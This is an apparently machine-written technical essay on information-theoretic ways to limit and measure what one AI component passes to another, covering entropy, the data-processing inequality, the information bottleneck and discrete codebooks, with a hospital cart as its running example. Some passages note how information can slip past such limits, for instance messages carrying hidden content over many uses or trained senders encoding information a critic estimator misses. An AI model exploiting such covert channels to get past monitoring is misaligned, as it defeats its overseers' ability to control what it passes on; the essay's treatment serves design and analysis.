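# Information-theoretic tools for bounding and measuring information flow between model components

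## Information flow between components, and how it is counted

Many AI systems consist of several components that pass results to one another. For example, a neural network may read raw data, while a planner, a rule engine or a second model acts on its output. Information theory offers a way to count, in bits, how much information passes between them. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) set out the theory for communication engineers, who usually want to get as much as possible through a noisy line. People who build AI systems from components often want instead to limit how much passes between them, or at least to measure it. In what follows, the sender is the component that passes something on, the message is what it passes, and the receiver is the component that acts on the message.

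### A running example

For example, a motorised cart might carry linen around a hospital. A camera on the cart feeds a vision network, the sender. The network sends one of eight symbols to a planner, the receiver, ten times a second. The planner is a short list of rules. The cart proceeds on "clear path" or "open door", slows down on "wet floor" or "trolley", stops on "person" or "unknown object", and turns back on "closed door" or "stairs".

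The cart would probably drive more smoothly if the designer had connected the planner to the network's full internal state, which is thousands of numbers per picture. But eight symbols are easier to interpret. An engineer who wants to know why the cart stopped can read one word in a log, and can check the planner's rules against all eight cases in an afternoon. Nobody can do that with thousands of real numbers. Using eight symbols also helps protect the privacy of patients who appear in the pictures, since a log that only records the word "person" reveals little about who the person was. Finally, dirt on the lens or a prankster's poster may corrupt a picture, but the most it can do to any one message is replace one symbol with another. That protection is limited, because sending "clear path" instead of "stairs" is enough to wreck the cart.

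### Entropy, divergence, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a message measures how uncertain an onlooker is about it before it arrives. If symbol m turns up with probability p(m), then

H(message) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

which is roughly the average number of yes-no questions that the onlooker needs to pin the symbol down. Eight equally likely symbols have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In a real corridor the path is clear much of the time. If "clear path" makes up half of all messages and the other seven symbols share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 2.40 bits. With natural logarithms the same formula gives nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

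Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once the onlooker knows something else. Suppose again that all eight symbols are equally likely, and that a visitor sees only what the cart does. If the cart stops, the visitor cannot tell whether the symbol was "person" or "unknown object". Each of the other three actions also has two possible causes, so H(message | action) = 1 bit.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions, p and q, over the same symbols:

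D(p‖q) = Σ p(m) log₂ [p(m) / q(m)].

Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explains divergence as a difference in description length, the extra bits per symbol an engineer uses by designing a code for q when the symbols follow p. If the engineer assumed eight equally likely symbols but half the messages are "clear path", the waste is 3 − 2.40, or about 0.60 bits per message. Swapping p and q gives 0.46 bits, so divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

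Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

I(message; action) = H(message) − H(message | action).

For the visitor this is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The quantity is symmetric, so the message also removes 2 bits of uncertainty about the action. It also equals the divergence of the true joint distribution from the one that would hold if the two variables were independent. In the example, each message-action pair that occurs has probability 1/8, but under independence it would have probability 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. The ratio is 4, which again gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) uses the divergence form because it is more general, covering discrete, continuous and mixed variables.

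Reversible relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged. If the network sent its eight symbols in a cipher, the mutual information between picture and message would stay the same, whether or not the planner had the key. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) show the consequences by building pairs of small networks that have the same mutual information with the input and with the correct label. In one pair, a single threshold is enough to read the label off one network's output, while the other network's output needs a more elaborate rule. In another pair, one network tolerates a little input noise better than the other. A designer who limits the information in the message in the hope of robustness therefore needs a further argument, because low mutual information does not by itself ensure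 robustness.

Capacity is the largest mutual information that a channel can carry under any distribution of inputs. Suppose the cart also has a one-bit alarm, "person ahead" or "nobody ahead", which travels over a bad radio link that flips 10% of the bits. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, the first chapter of his textbook, treats a disk drive with the same fault and names the model the binary symmetric channel. When both alarm values are equally likely, one bit goes in. The flips leave

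0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about what the sender put in, so about 0.53 bits get through per use. No other mix of inputs does better, and 0.53 is the capacity. If somebody stands ahead of the cart only 5% of the time, the same link carries just 0.12 bits per use.

Noise can make a channel's capacity lower than the logarithm of its number of symbols. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh describe an imaginary typewriter with 27 keys, each equally likely to print its own character or either of the two neighbouring ones. Its capacity is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits per keystroke, the same as a typewriter with nine keys that always print the correct character.

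Noise slows communication over a channel but does not stop it. MacKay's simplest remedy is to send every bit three times and take a majority vote, which cuts the error rate from 10% to about 3% but takes three uses of the channel per bit. A limit on the information sent per use therefore limits the total only if the number of uses is also limited.

### Why processing cannot add information

Now follow a picture all the way through the cart. The input goes to the network, the network sends a message, and the planner turns the message into an action. Assume that the planner sees nothing of the picture except the message. Once the message is fixed, the action then has no further dependence on the input, and mathematicians say that input, message and action form a Markov chain. The data-processing inequality states that in such a chain

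I(input; action) ≤ I(input; message).

The proof takes a few lines. Count what message and action jointly reveal about the input, in two different orders:

I(input; message, action) = I(input; message) + I(input; action | message)

I(input; message, action) = I(input; action) + I(input; message | action)

The terms with a vertical bar are conditional mutual informations, which measure the mutual information of two variables given a third, averaged over the third variable's values. I(input; action | message) is zero by assumption. The other conditional term cannot be negative because it is an average of divergences. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives the inequality.

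Two more steps give a bound that anybody can compute. Since I(input; message) = H(message) − H(message | input), and the conditional entropy of a message from a finite list cannot fall below zero, the mutual information is at most H(message). And if the list has K possible messages, log₂ K − H(message) is exactly the divergence of the message distribution from a uniform one, which again cannot be negative. Altogether:

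I(input; action) ≤ I(input; message) ≤ H(message) ≤ log₂ K.

In the corridor where half the messages are "clear path", and with a network that always gives the same symbol for the same picture, the chain is 1.66 ≤ 2.40 ≤ 2.40 ≤ 3 bits. The last figure is attractive because it does not depend on the network's size, its weights, its training data or the pictures it sees. A designer can calculate it from the list of symbols before any training.

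The bound depends on the assumption, though. If the planner has its own sonar or shares memory with the network, the action can depend on the scene in front of the cart by a route that the inequality does not cover. If the planner can detect that a message failed to arrive, silence is a ninth symbol. The bound also applies per message, so ten messages a second at 3 bits each can carry 30 bits a second. At that rate, the network could in principle transmit one raw colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels in about eleven hours. Nothing in the cart's design makes this likely, but the inequality alone does not rule it out.

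A similar rule holds for longer chains. As Foresti and colleagues state it, the information between the two ends can never exceed the information across any link in between. A single link that carries little information therefore limits the information between the ends, wherever it sits, provided that everything passes through it.

### When the figure is infinite

If the designer replaces the eight symbols with a danger score that can be any real number between −1 and 1, that single number will, in theory, usually carry an infinite amount of information about the picture.

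For continuous variables, mutual information is generally defined by dividing the range of each variable into finitely many cells and computing the mutual information between the cell labels. Its value is the least upper bound over all possible divisions. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses this definition in a short proof. If the range of the score is divided into n equally probable cells, the pictures whose scores fall in a given cell form a matching cell of inputs. The input's label then determines the score's label, so the mutual information between the labels is log₂ n bits: 3 bits for 8 cells, 10 for 1,024, and 20 for about a million. Because the score is continuous, n can grow without limit, so the mutual information between picture and score is infinite. It is still infinite if a continuous map meets these conditions over only part of the input range, although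 the mutual information between labels then grows more slowly with n. In the simplest case, a variable compared with itself, lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) give the mutual information as the variable's entropy if it is discrete and as infinity otherwise.

This proof assumes that the message itself has a continuous distribution, which a wide network layer often lacks. Amjad and Geiger show, without this assumption, that the mutual information is infinite for almost every setting of the weights if the input's distribution has a continuous part. Their theorem covers several common activation functions (the fixed curve that each artificial neuron applies to its summed input), including the sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU. With step functions and the plain ReLU, the mutual information can be finite, because these functions may map whole regions of input to a single value. *GILBO* (Alemi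 and Fischer, 2018) gives a simple example, a function that returns only the sign of a number between −1 and 1 and so passes exactly 1 bit.

Cameras deliver whole-number pixel values and computers round everything, so in practice the mutual information is finite. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) keeps to discrete image inputs for this reason, and recommends added noise or rounding for continuous ones. But a finite figure can be as unhelpful as an infinite one. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out that a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions almost always maps different inputs to different outputs, even if the outputs differ only slightly. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the inputs, whatever the network has learned.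 With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits before, during and after training. Earlier researchers had seen the figure change because they first sorted the activations into bins, and Goldfeld and colleagues show that a different bin size produces a different curve.

Rounding by the computer does not solve the problem with the danger score either. Alemi and Fischer calculate that storing a uniformly distributed number between −1 and 1 in the usual 32-bit format preserves 26 bits of information about it. By the data-processing inequality, nothing downstream can carry more than that about the original number, but 26 bits could distinguish about 67 million pictures.

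Adding noise deliberately works better. For a signal with average power at most 1 and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²). The danger score stays within this power limit, so it can carry at most 3.33 bits when σ is 0.1 and 6.64 bits when σ is 0.01. Goldfeld and colleagues added this kind of noise to every hidden neuron of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network made 50 validation errors without noise, 51 when σ was 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. This suggests that noise can limit information with little loss of accuracy, at least on an easy task. The noise must be present when the system runs. If an analyst adds it only to take a measurement, the finite result describes a noisier system than the one in use. Either way, a bit count for a real-valued message means little without the noise level or rounding grid.

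### Three meanings of "bounded"

An engineer who reports that the flow from network to planner is "at most 3 bits" may mean an average. Mutual information is an average over one stated distribution, so it can hide rare events. Suppose the message has a spare 100-bit field, which the network leaves at zero for 999 pictures in 1,000 and fills with unpredictable details of a patient's face for the remaining one. The mutual information between picture and field is about 0.11 bits per picture, even though the field carries 100 bits about that one patient's face. The figure also can't be relied on for next month's pictures if the hospital moves the cart to another ward or somebody starts choosing what the camera sees, since either could change the distribution.

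The engineer may instead mean a maximum over all inputs, such as capacity or log₂ K. The cart's limit of 3 bits per message holds in every ward and whatever a prankster does. But the maximum can be well above what ordinary traffic carries. The alarm link, for example, has a capacity of 0.53 bits even where ordinary traffic carries 0.12. For rich messages, the maximum may be too large to be useful. A message of 64 numbers at 32 bits each has a limit of 2,048 bits.

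The 3 bits may instead be an estimate computed from recorded pairs of pictures and messages. The value then depends on the estimation procedure as well as on the cart. Foresti and colleagues compared several families of estimator and found "no universal winner". Many estimators also approach the true value from below. Alemi and Fischer measured the information between an image generator's hidden code and its pictures, and got 41 nats with a quick method and 87 with a slow one for the same generator. Both are valid lower bounds. A lower bound shows that at least that much information gets through, but a designer who wants to limit the flow needs an upper bound. Alemi and Fischer doubt that their bound would help to keep information low.

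Researchers disagree about which of these a designer should rely on. Proponents of the information bottleneck would train the sender to pass as little information as its task allows, by penalizing the information in its messages. Proponents of fixed capacity would set the available symbols and the number of messages before training, so that the limit holds whatever training produces. Others would leave the channel as it is and use mutual-information estimators to measure how much information crosses it. Some would measure a different quantity, such as how much information a receiver with limited decoding ability can extract, or how much a message improves an observer's chance of guessing a secret.

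## The case for training a component to pass little: the information bottleneck

A designer who fixes the cart's eight symbols in advance has to guess which distinctions the planner will need. Proponents of the information bottleneck prefer to let training find them. They argue that the right limit depends on the task, since braking for people requires less information about a picture than recognising them would. So they pick a target, which is what the receiver has to get right, and train the sender to keep the information that predicts it and drop the rest.

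*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) fills a gap in the older theory of lossy compression. That theory finds the fewest bits that keep a signal's distortion below a set level, but the engineer has to supply the measure of distortion. For speech, nobody knows the right measure, because it depends on which parts of the sound a listener's brain uses. The paper replaces the measure with a second variable, the target, which determines what information is relevant. The relevant information is whatever identifies the words if the target is a transcript, or whatever identifies the voice if the target is the speaker's name. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so the signal can be compressed a great deal.

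### The objective and the equations that solve it

In the original method the sender is a table of probabilities, p(m|x), which lists how often it sends message m when the input is x. Tishby and colleagues choose the table that minimises

I(input; message) − β I(message; target).

The first term is the rate, and β sets how many bits of rate one bit of information about the target offsets. At β = 0 the best sender gives the same message for every input, and as β grows the best message becomes more detailed. The message depends on the target only through the input, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the target than the input does.

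Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives three equations that the best sender must satisfy together:

p(m|x) = p(m) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|m)]) / Z(x)

p(m) = Σₓ p(x) p(m|x)

p(y|m) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(m|x) p(x) / p(m)

Here y is the target, the divergence D is in nats, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for input x add up to 1. The first equation gives higher probability to messages that are common and that lead to nearly the same prediction as the input itself. The divergence in the exponent serves as the distortion measure, which follows from the derivation and doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

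Each equation depends on the solutions to the others, so Tishby and colleagues start with a guess for the table and repeatedly update the three distributions in turn. Each update minimises the same function while holding the other two distributions fixed, and that function has a lower bound, so the procedure converges. Different starting guesses may lead to different solutions, and the procedure requires the full joint distribution of inputs and targets.

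The choice of mutual information for both terms began as an intuition. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that researchers only later connected the method to a well-posed coding problem (compression where the receiver outputs probabilities and incurs a logarithmic penalty for being wrong).

### Four pictures and two labels

Suppose the cart sees four kinds of picture equally often: a person in its path, a bed in its path, a clear corridor, and a poster of a person on a side wall. The target is whether a human driver braked within the next second. Drivers braked 90% of the time for the person and the bed, and 10% of the time for the clear corridor and the poster. Identifying the kind of picture takes 2 bits, but it provides only 0.53 bits of information about braking.

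Suppose the sender has two symbols, A and B, and β = 2. It starts by sending A for 80% of the person and bed pictures and for 20% of the others. Braking then follows A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and follows B with probability 0.26. The braking probabilities for a person picture diverge from A's by 0.08 nats and from B's by 0.92 nats. This gives A a weight of e^(−2 × 0.08) ≈ 0.85 and B a weight of e^(−2 × 0.92) ≈ 0.16. Both symbols are equally common, so normalising these weights gives A for 84% of person pictures. Further rounds raise this to 88%, then 90%, and it settles at 94.6%.

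| β | Share of person and bed pictures sent as A | I(picture; message) | I(message; braking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.6% | 0.70 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 5 | 99.98% | 1.00 bits | 0.53 bits |

At β = 5, the message carries nearly all the information the picture gives about braking, using half the bits needed to identify the picture. Below about β = 1.56, the best message carries no information.

The sender never separates the person from the bed. Both have the same braking odds, so the first update gives them the same probabilities, whatever the starting guess. The method is attractive because nobody had to specify in advance that this distinction was useless. But it is useless only for this target, so if the hospital later wants the cart to greet people and not beds, it has to retrain the sender.

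The solution at β = 2 is also a safety concern. The sender saves bits by sending the wrong symbol at random, so for 5.4% of people it sends the symbol for a clear corridor. The objective counts bits and adds no extra penalty for that mistake.

### From probability tables to neural networks

A table with a row for every possible camera picture is out of the question. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced the table with a neural network and the two mutual informations with bounds that a computer can calculate from samples. They also moved the weight to the other term and kept the name β for it, so that a large β in their paper means strong compression. To avoid confusion, call their weight λ. They maximise

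I(message; target) − λ I(input; message),

which has the same solutions as the original objective when λ = 1/β.

The first term equals H(target) − H(target | message). The conditional entropy requires the true probability of each target given each message, p(y|m), which nobody knows. Alemi and colleagues put a second network in its place, a decoder that outputs its own probabilities q(y|m). A divergence cannot be negative, so using q instead of p can only make the average of −log q(y|m) too large. Therefore

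I(message; target) ≥ H(target) + average of log q(y|m).

The data fix H(target), so training can ignore it. What remains is the ordinary classification loss that most networks already minimise.

The rate has a similar problem. It depends on p(m), the overall distribution of messages, and computing that would mean averaging the sender's output over every possible picture. Alemi and colleagues substitute a reference distribution r(m), usually a standard Gaussian. The substitution adds a known kind of error:

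average of D(p(m|x) ‖ r(m)) = I(input; message) + D(p(m) ‖ r(m)).

The last term cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the information in the message. The closer the reference is to the real mix of messages, the tighter the bound. Putting both bounds together gives the loss for one training example with picture x and target y:

average over m of [−log q(y|m)] + λ D(p(m|x) ‖ r(m)).

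The sender has to be noisy, since an exact real number would make the rate infinite. For each number in the message, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the system draws the number from that Gaussian. With a standard Gaussian as the reference, the number costs

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture is pure noise and has a penalty of zero. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 2.32 nats, or about 3.3 bits.

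Training adjusts weights by following gradients, but a random draw has no gradient. We can solve this by writing the message as m = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard Gaussian that doesn't depend on the weights. Once ε is drawn, the message is an ordinary function of μ and σ. It changes by 1 for each unit of μ and by ε for each unit of σ. Gradients can then flow from the decoder back into the sender, and a single draw per picture gives the right gradient on average.

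*On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) notes that the neural version adds the assumption that the prediction depends on the input only through the message, as in the cart's chain from picture to action.

In early experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues cut the error rate of a simple network from 1.38% to 1.13%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photograph, they trained a sender on features from an existing network that classified 80.4% of the photographs correctly. With λ = 0.01, the new classifier reached 80.12% accuracy while its messages carried about 45 bits. With λ = 0, the messages carried more than 10,000 bits and accuracy fell to 78.87%. So a sender can discard almost everything with little or no loss of accuracy. But a label from 1,000 classes needs at most 10 bits, so about 35 of the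 45 bits could carry something else.

Alemi and colleagues also attacked their classifiers with small changes to the pictures, trying to get 30 photographs labelled "soccer ball". Every attack on the ordinary networks worked. Against the bottleneck, 17 of the 30 worked, and the changes had to be much larger. The other 13 still made the classifier give a different wrong label, which can be safer, as when a cart mistakes stairs for a trolley instead of a clear path.

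Shwartz-Ziv went further and argued that ordinary training compresses hidden layers without any penalty, which other researchers dispute.

### When the input settles the label

The drivers in the four-picture case were inconsistent. Suppose instead that they always brake for the person and the bed and never for the other two, so that the picture determines the label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) show in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that the trade-off then breaks down.

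Their proof starts from the fact that the message cannot hold more information about the target than about the input. The objective is therefore at most (1 − λ) I(message; target), which is at most (1 − λ) H(target). A sender that transmits the exact label reaches this maximum for every λ between 0 and 1, so changing λ within that range does not change the best message. At λ = 1, sending the exact label scores the same as sending nothing or sending any of a range of messages in between.

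The messages in between can be poor summaries. For example, a sender might transmit the correct label with probability α and otherwise send "don't brake". Its message carries as much information about the label as about the picture, so no sender can convey more about the label at the same rate. With α = 1/2, the sender is therefore an optimal compressor even though the cart fails to brake for half of the people in its path. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that finding useful summaries requires a criterion beyond the bottleneck's.

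This applies to much of ordinary machine learning. Most classification datasets contain each picture once, with one label, so the label is a function of the picture in the training data. If the labels are slightly noisy, the same problems hold approximately. Penalising the entropy of the message instead of its mutual information with the input, a variant called the deterministic information bottleneck, doesn't help either.

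Kolchinsky and colleagues checked the theory on MNIST with a message of two noisy numbers. By varying λ they could find only three kinds of solution: no compression, the exact label with nothing extra, and an empty message. They then squared the rate, maximising

I(message; target) − λ I(input; message)².

Squaring the rate makes each additional bit add more to the penalty than the last, so each λ has a single best rate. If the label carries 1 bit, that rate is 1/(2λ) bits, capped at 1, so λ = 1 gives half a bit. On MNIST, models trained with the new objective sorted the digits into 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 group as λ rose from 0.05 to 2.

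This restores control over the amount of compression, but the groups were arbitrary. In one run with three groups, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own group, and the remaining eight digits shared the third. Other runs grouped them differently. An engineer therefore has no reason to expect mild compression to merge similar things, such as beds and trolleys.

A proponent can reply that a designer usually wants the message to carry the whole label and nothing else, which is the one solution the ordinary objective finds reliably. Kolchinsky and colleagues concede this. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck, a variant that *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) compares with the others, explicitly targets that solution. It penalises I(input; message | target), the information the message carries about the input once the target is known, so a message that carries only the label incurs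 no penalty.

I find no fault with this reply in theory, but training is less forgiving.

In the MNIST experiment, the message became empty at λ ≈ 0.45, well below the theoretical value of 1, so too heavy a penalty can still remove all information about the label. The objection is also weaker when the target is noisy, as rewards and human driving decisions often are.

### The rate on unfamiliar inputs

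The rate is an upper bound on the information only on average over the training pictures, so it does not limit the information passed for any single picture. In the Gaussian sender above, a number with σ = 0.5 and μ = 20 counts as about 289 bits. Training discourages such values on the pictures it covers, but nothing prevents the network from producing one for a picture unlike those.

In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) trained a bottleneck classifier on small pictures of clothing, then computed the rate for each picture in several new sets. A picture of random noise had a higher rate than a normal clothing picture in 97.6% of comparisons, where 50% would be chance. The figure was 92.7% for handwritten digits, 89.7% for upside-down clothes and 68.7% for mirror-image clothes.

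So the bound tends to loosen on strange inputs, which is when a designer would most like it to hold. But the cart could use this to detect such inputs, by logging the rate of each message and stopping when the rate jumps. As the mirror images show, this alarm can miss a modest change to the input, because the rate can stay almost the same.

A designer could also clip the means and fix the noise, which would cap the information for every input. The cap would then come from the channel's design rather than the training objective.

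### Bottlenecks between modules

The experiments so far put a bottleneck inside one classifier. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, put one between agents that learn to cooperate. Each agent sends a list of real numbers to a scheduler, a network that combines all the messages and returns one to each agent. Because there is no label to predict, training maximizes the agents' expected reward minus a penalty for the divergence of each message from a Gaussian reference.

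In a chase game with four predators and two prey, the predators trained this way scored highest against four of five sets of prey. Against the fifth they scored 22.7, behind a rival method's 32.5. A reference with a variance of 1 worked better than tighter or looser ones. To fit the messages within limited bandwidth, Wang and colleagues supplemented the penalty with a layer that clips the variance of the messages when the system runs.

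Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* that an ordinary bottleneck has to read the whole input before compressing it, so the compressor may itself fail on new inputs. They split the input in two. The receiver always sees the first part, its own surroundings. The second part comes from a source meant to be used sparingly, such as a planner, the location of a goal or another agent's message. A small network sets the probability of consulting this source based only on the surroundings. If the random draw comes out against consulting it, the receiver gets random noise instead, and no part of the system reads the source.

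They trained agents in two-room mazes and tested them in larger ones, with the goal's location as the costly source:

| Method | Success with 6 rooms | Success with 12 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 66% | 49% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 72% | 55% |
| Bandwidth bottleneck | 82% | 60% |

The ordinary bottleneck in this comparison is *InfoBot* (2019), an earlier method that consults the goal at every step. In another test, agents that could call a planner made 72% of their calls near junctions, where the advice matters most. In a task with six cooperating agents, the agents read each other's messages only 23% of the time but came slightly closer to their destinations than agents that always communicated.

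When the gate is closed, the model does not read the source, so the source cannot leak. When the gate is open, the restriction is weaker than the paper's figures in bits suggest, because the method treats the message as an exact function of its inputs, and an exact value has an infinite divergence from a Gaussian reference. The reported 3.92 bits for navigation are better read as a training penalty than as a limit on the information passed.

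More recent systems often combine a learned penalty with another kind of limit. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) trains cooperating agents with a rate penalty and also rounds each message to the nearest of 16 learned codewords. A gate controls whether an agent sends anything.

| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode |
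|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Full communication | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Bottleneck alone | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Bottleneck, codewords and gate | 38.8% | 800 |

The penalty applies to the message before rounding. It still bounds the information in the rounded message, by the data-processing inequality, but the firm limit is the 4 bits needed to identify one of 16 codewords. The bottleneck alone used almost as many bits as full communication and performed worse, so most of the saving seems to come from the codewords and the gate.

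Learned compression can also be used between language models that exchange hidden states instead of text. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) trains a separate model to replace a long series of hidden states with a short one, while the receiving model stays fixed. The separate model is trained to keep the receiver's behaviour close to what the full series would produce. Even a short series can hold a lot of information, since according to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a token of text carries at most 15 to 17 bits and a hidden state holds roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

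A bottleneck can also limit what a language model reads from a user's prompt. *RIB-Guard* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter that masks parts of the prompt to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. A separate network estimates the remaining risk during training. The paper reports better resistance to single-prompt jailbreaks and competitive performance on harmless prompts. Other researchers add bottleneck terms to models that predict human-named concepts.

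*DyGRO-VLA* (2026) applies the bottleneck objective to a robotics model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It replaces the usual rate with an estimate from a critic, a network trained to tell true pairs of image and message from shuffled ones. This avoids choosing a reference distribution, but the estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by encoding information in a form the critic doesn't detect, without removing it from the message.

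The least favourable recent result for the variational method comes from the same field. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares two ways to restrict what a vision component passes to the component that generates a robot's actions. The first is a hard budget that allows only a small number of visual tokens (the vectors that represent the picture), whose contents depend on the instruction. This budget raised average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, from 83.2% to 97.0%. The second, the penalty of Alemi and colleagues applied to each token, lowered success both with and without the budget.

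This counts against a common way of training a bottleneck more than against the idea behind it, since the budget also forces the sender to select what the task needs. But it suggests that designers shouldn't expect the penalty to improve a system just because it improved image classifiers in 2016. The budget is also an incomplete limit, because it restricts the number of vectors but not the number of bits each one carries.

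## The case for fixing the channel's capacity by design

Proponents of fixed capacity would add a limit in bits to a budget like the robot model's. To calculate that limit from the design, they either choose a format with a finite number of possible messages or add a known amount of noise to a signal of known strength.

Such a limit can be known without collecting samples or trusting an estimator. Unlike a trained penalty, it is also guaranteed to hold for every input, including hostile ones. A prankster with a copy of the cart's vision network and unlimited time to fool it can choose which of the eight symbols it sends, but cannot make it send anything else.

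A designer doesn't have to guess the right eight symbols, because they can set just the number of symbols and let the model learn what each one means during training.

### Learned codebooks

The standard way to do this comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), which introduced the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder). The sender and receiver share a codebook, which is a numbered list of vectors. The sender's network produces a vector, and the system finds the nearest codebook entry. The sender only has to send that entry's number, which the receiver uses to look up the codebook vector.

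Suppose the codebook has four entries, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the sender produces (0.9, 0.3). Its squared distances to the entries are 0.10, 1.30, 3.70 and 2.50, so the message is "entry 1" and the receiver uses (1, 0). With four entries, the message carries at most 2 bits, whatever the sender produces.

The lookup stops the sender from learning because the gradient through it is zero almost everywhere. Changing the sender's output from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.31), for example, leaves the message unchanged. VQ-VAE avoids this with a straight-through gradient, which ignores the lookup in the backward pass. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's vector, (1, 0), and applies it unchanged to the sender's output. If a larger second coordinate would help the receiver, the second coordinate of the sender's output grows until (0, 1) becomes the nearest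 entry. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that these gradients are biased but effective. The bias may reduce accuracy, but it cannot raise the capacity limit, which depends only on the number of codebook entries.

Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, use codebooks for messages between the parts of a larger network. They cut each message vector into G segments and replace every segment with the nearest of L entries in one shared codebook. The codebook gets no gradient from the task itself, so they add two terms to the loss:

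task loss + (1/G) Σ [ ‖sg(s) − e‖² + 0.25 ‖s − sg(e)‖² ].

Here s is a segment, e is its nearest entry, the sum runs over the segments, and sg marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. One term moves the entry towards the segment, and the other, with a quarter of the weight, keeps the segment close to its entry.

A message with G slots, each filled from a codebook of L entries, can take L^G values, so the capacity is G log₂ L bits. Eight slots filled from a 512-entry codebook carry at most 8 × 9 = 72 bits. A message of 1,024 half-precision numbers, at 16 bits each, can carry up to 16,384 bits, about 228 times as many. Doubling the codebook size raises the 72 bits to only 80, while doubling the number of slots raises it to 144.

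Even 72 bits allow nearly five sextillion different messages, so an engineer could not check the receiver's behaviour on each one, as they could with the cart's eight symbols. And because the messages' meanings are learned in training, the log would show "entry 317" instead of "wet floor". A designer who wants readable messages can require yes-or-no answers about human-named concepts, which take one bit each.

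Learned codebooks can also collapse, which means that training stops using many of the entries. Collapse does no harm to the limit but wastes capacity. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, avoid it by dropping the learned codebook. Their sender produces a handful of numbers, usually fewer than ten, and the system rounds each one to a fixed set of values. A survey, *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025), gives the rule for one number z as

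round((L/2) × tanh(z)),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With L = 5, an output of 0.6 becomes 2.5 × 0.54 = 1.34 and rounds to 1, and the possible values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Six such numbers give 5⁶ = 15,625 messages, or 13.9 bits. (If L is even, this formula produces L + 1 values, so a designer should count the values and not rely on L.) Mentzer and colleagues got results competitive with learned codebooks in image generation, depth estimation and colourisation.

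### What rounding does to accuracy

Rounding throws information away, so one might expect it to make a system worse. It often doesn't. The cooperating agents of Farooq and Iqbal did better with 16 codewords than with full communication, and Liu and colleagues found something similar inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They tested it on questions about pictures of coloured shapes:

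| Messages between positions | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | 97.75% | 76.00% | 57.25% |
| Rounded, 1 segment | 98.50% | 80.50% | 58.50% |
| Rounded, 8 segments | 98.75% | 88.00% | 62.67% |
| Rounded, 16 segments | 98.00% | 84.00% | 61.33% |

They also rounded the messages in networks that predict how objects move in eight Atari games. The average score rose in all eight, for example from 0.14 to 0.30 in Pong. Only five of the reported p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, though the paper describes six of the gains as statistically significant and the other two as marginal. The gain in Boxing (p = 0.69) could easily be chance.

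Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a short list of messages might help. Take a fixed codebook and any score that depends on the message and never exceeds α in size. With probability at least 1 − δ, each message's contribution to the average score on n examples lies within

α √[(G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

of its true value. The term G ln L is simply the capacity in nats. For eight slots, 512 entries, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 5% of α. Their corresponding bound for 1,024 unrounded numbers is about 70% of α plus a further term for noise, which guarantees very little. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the unrounded network generalises badly.

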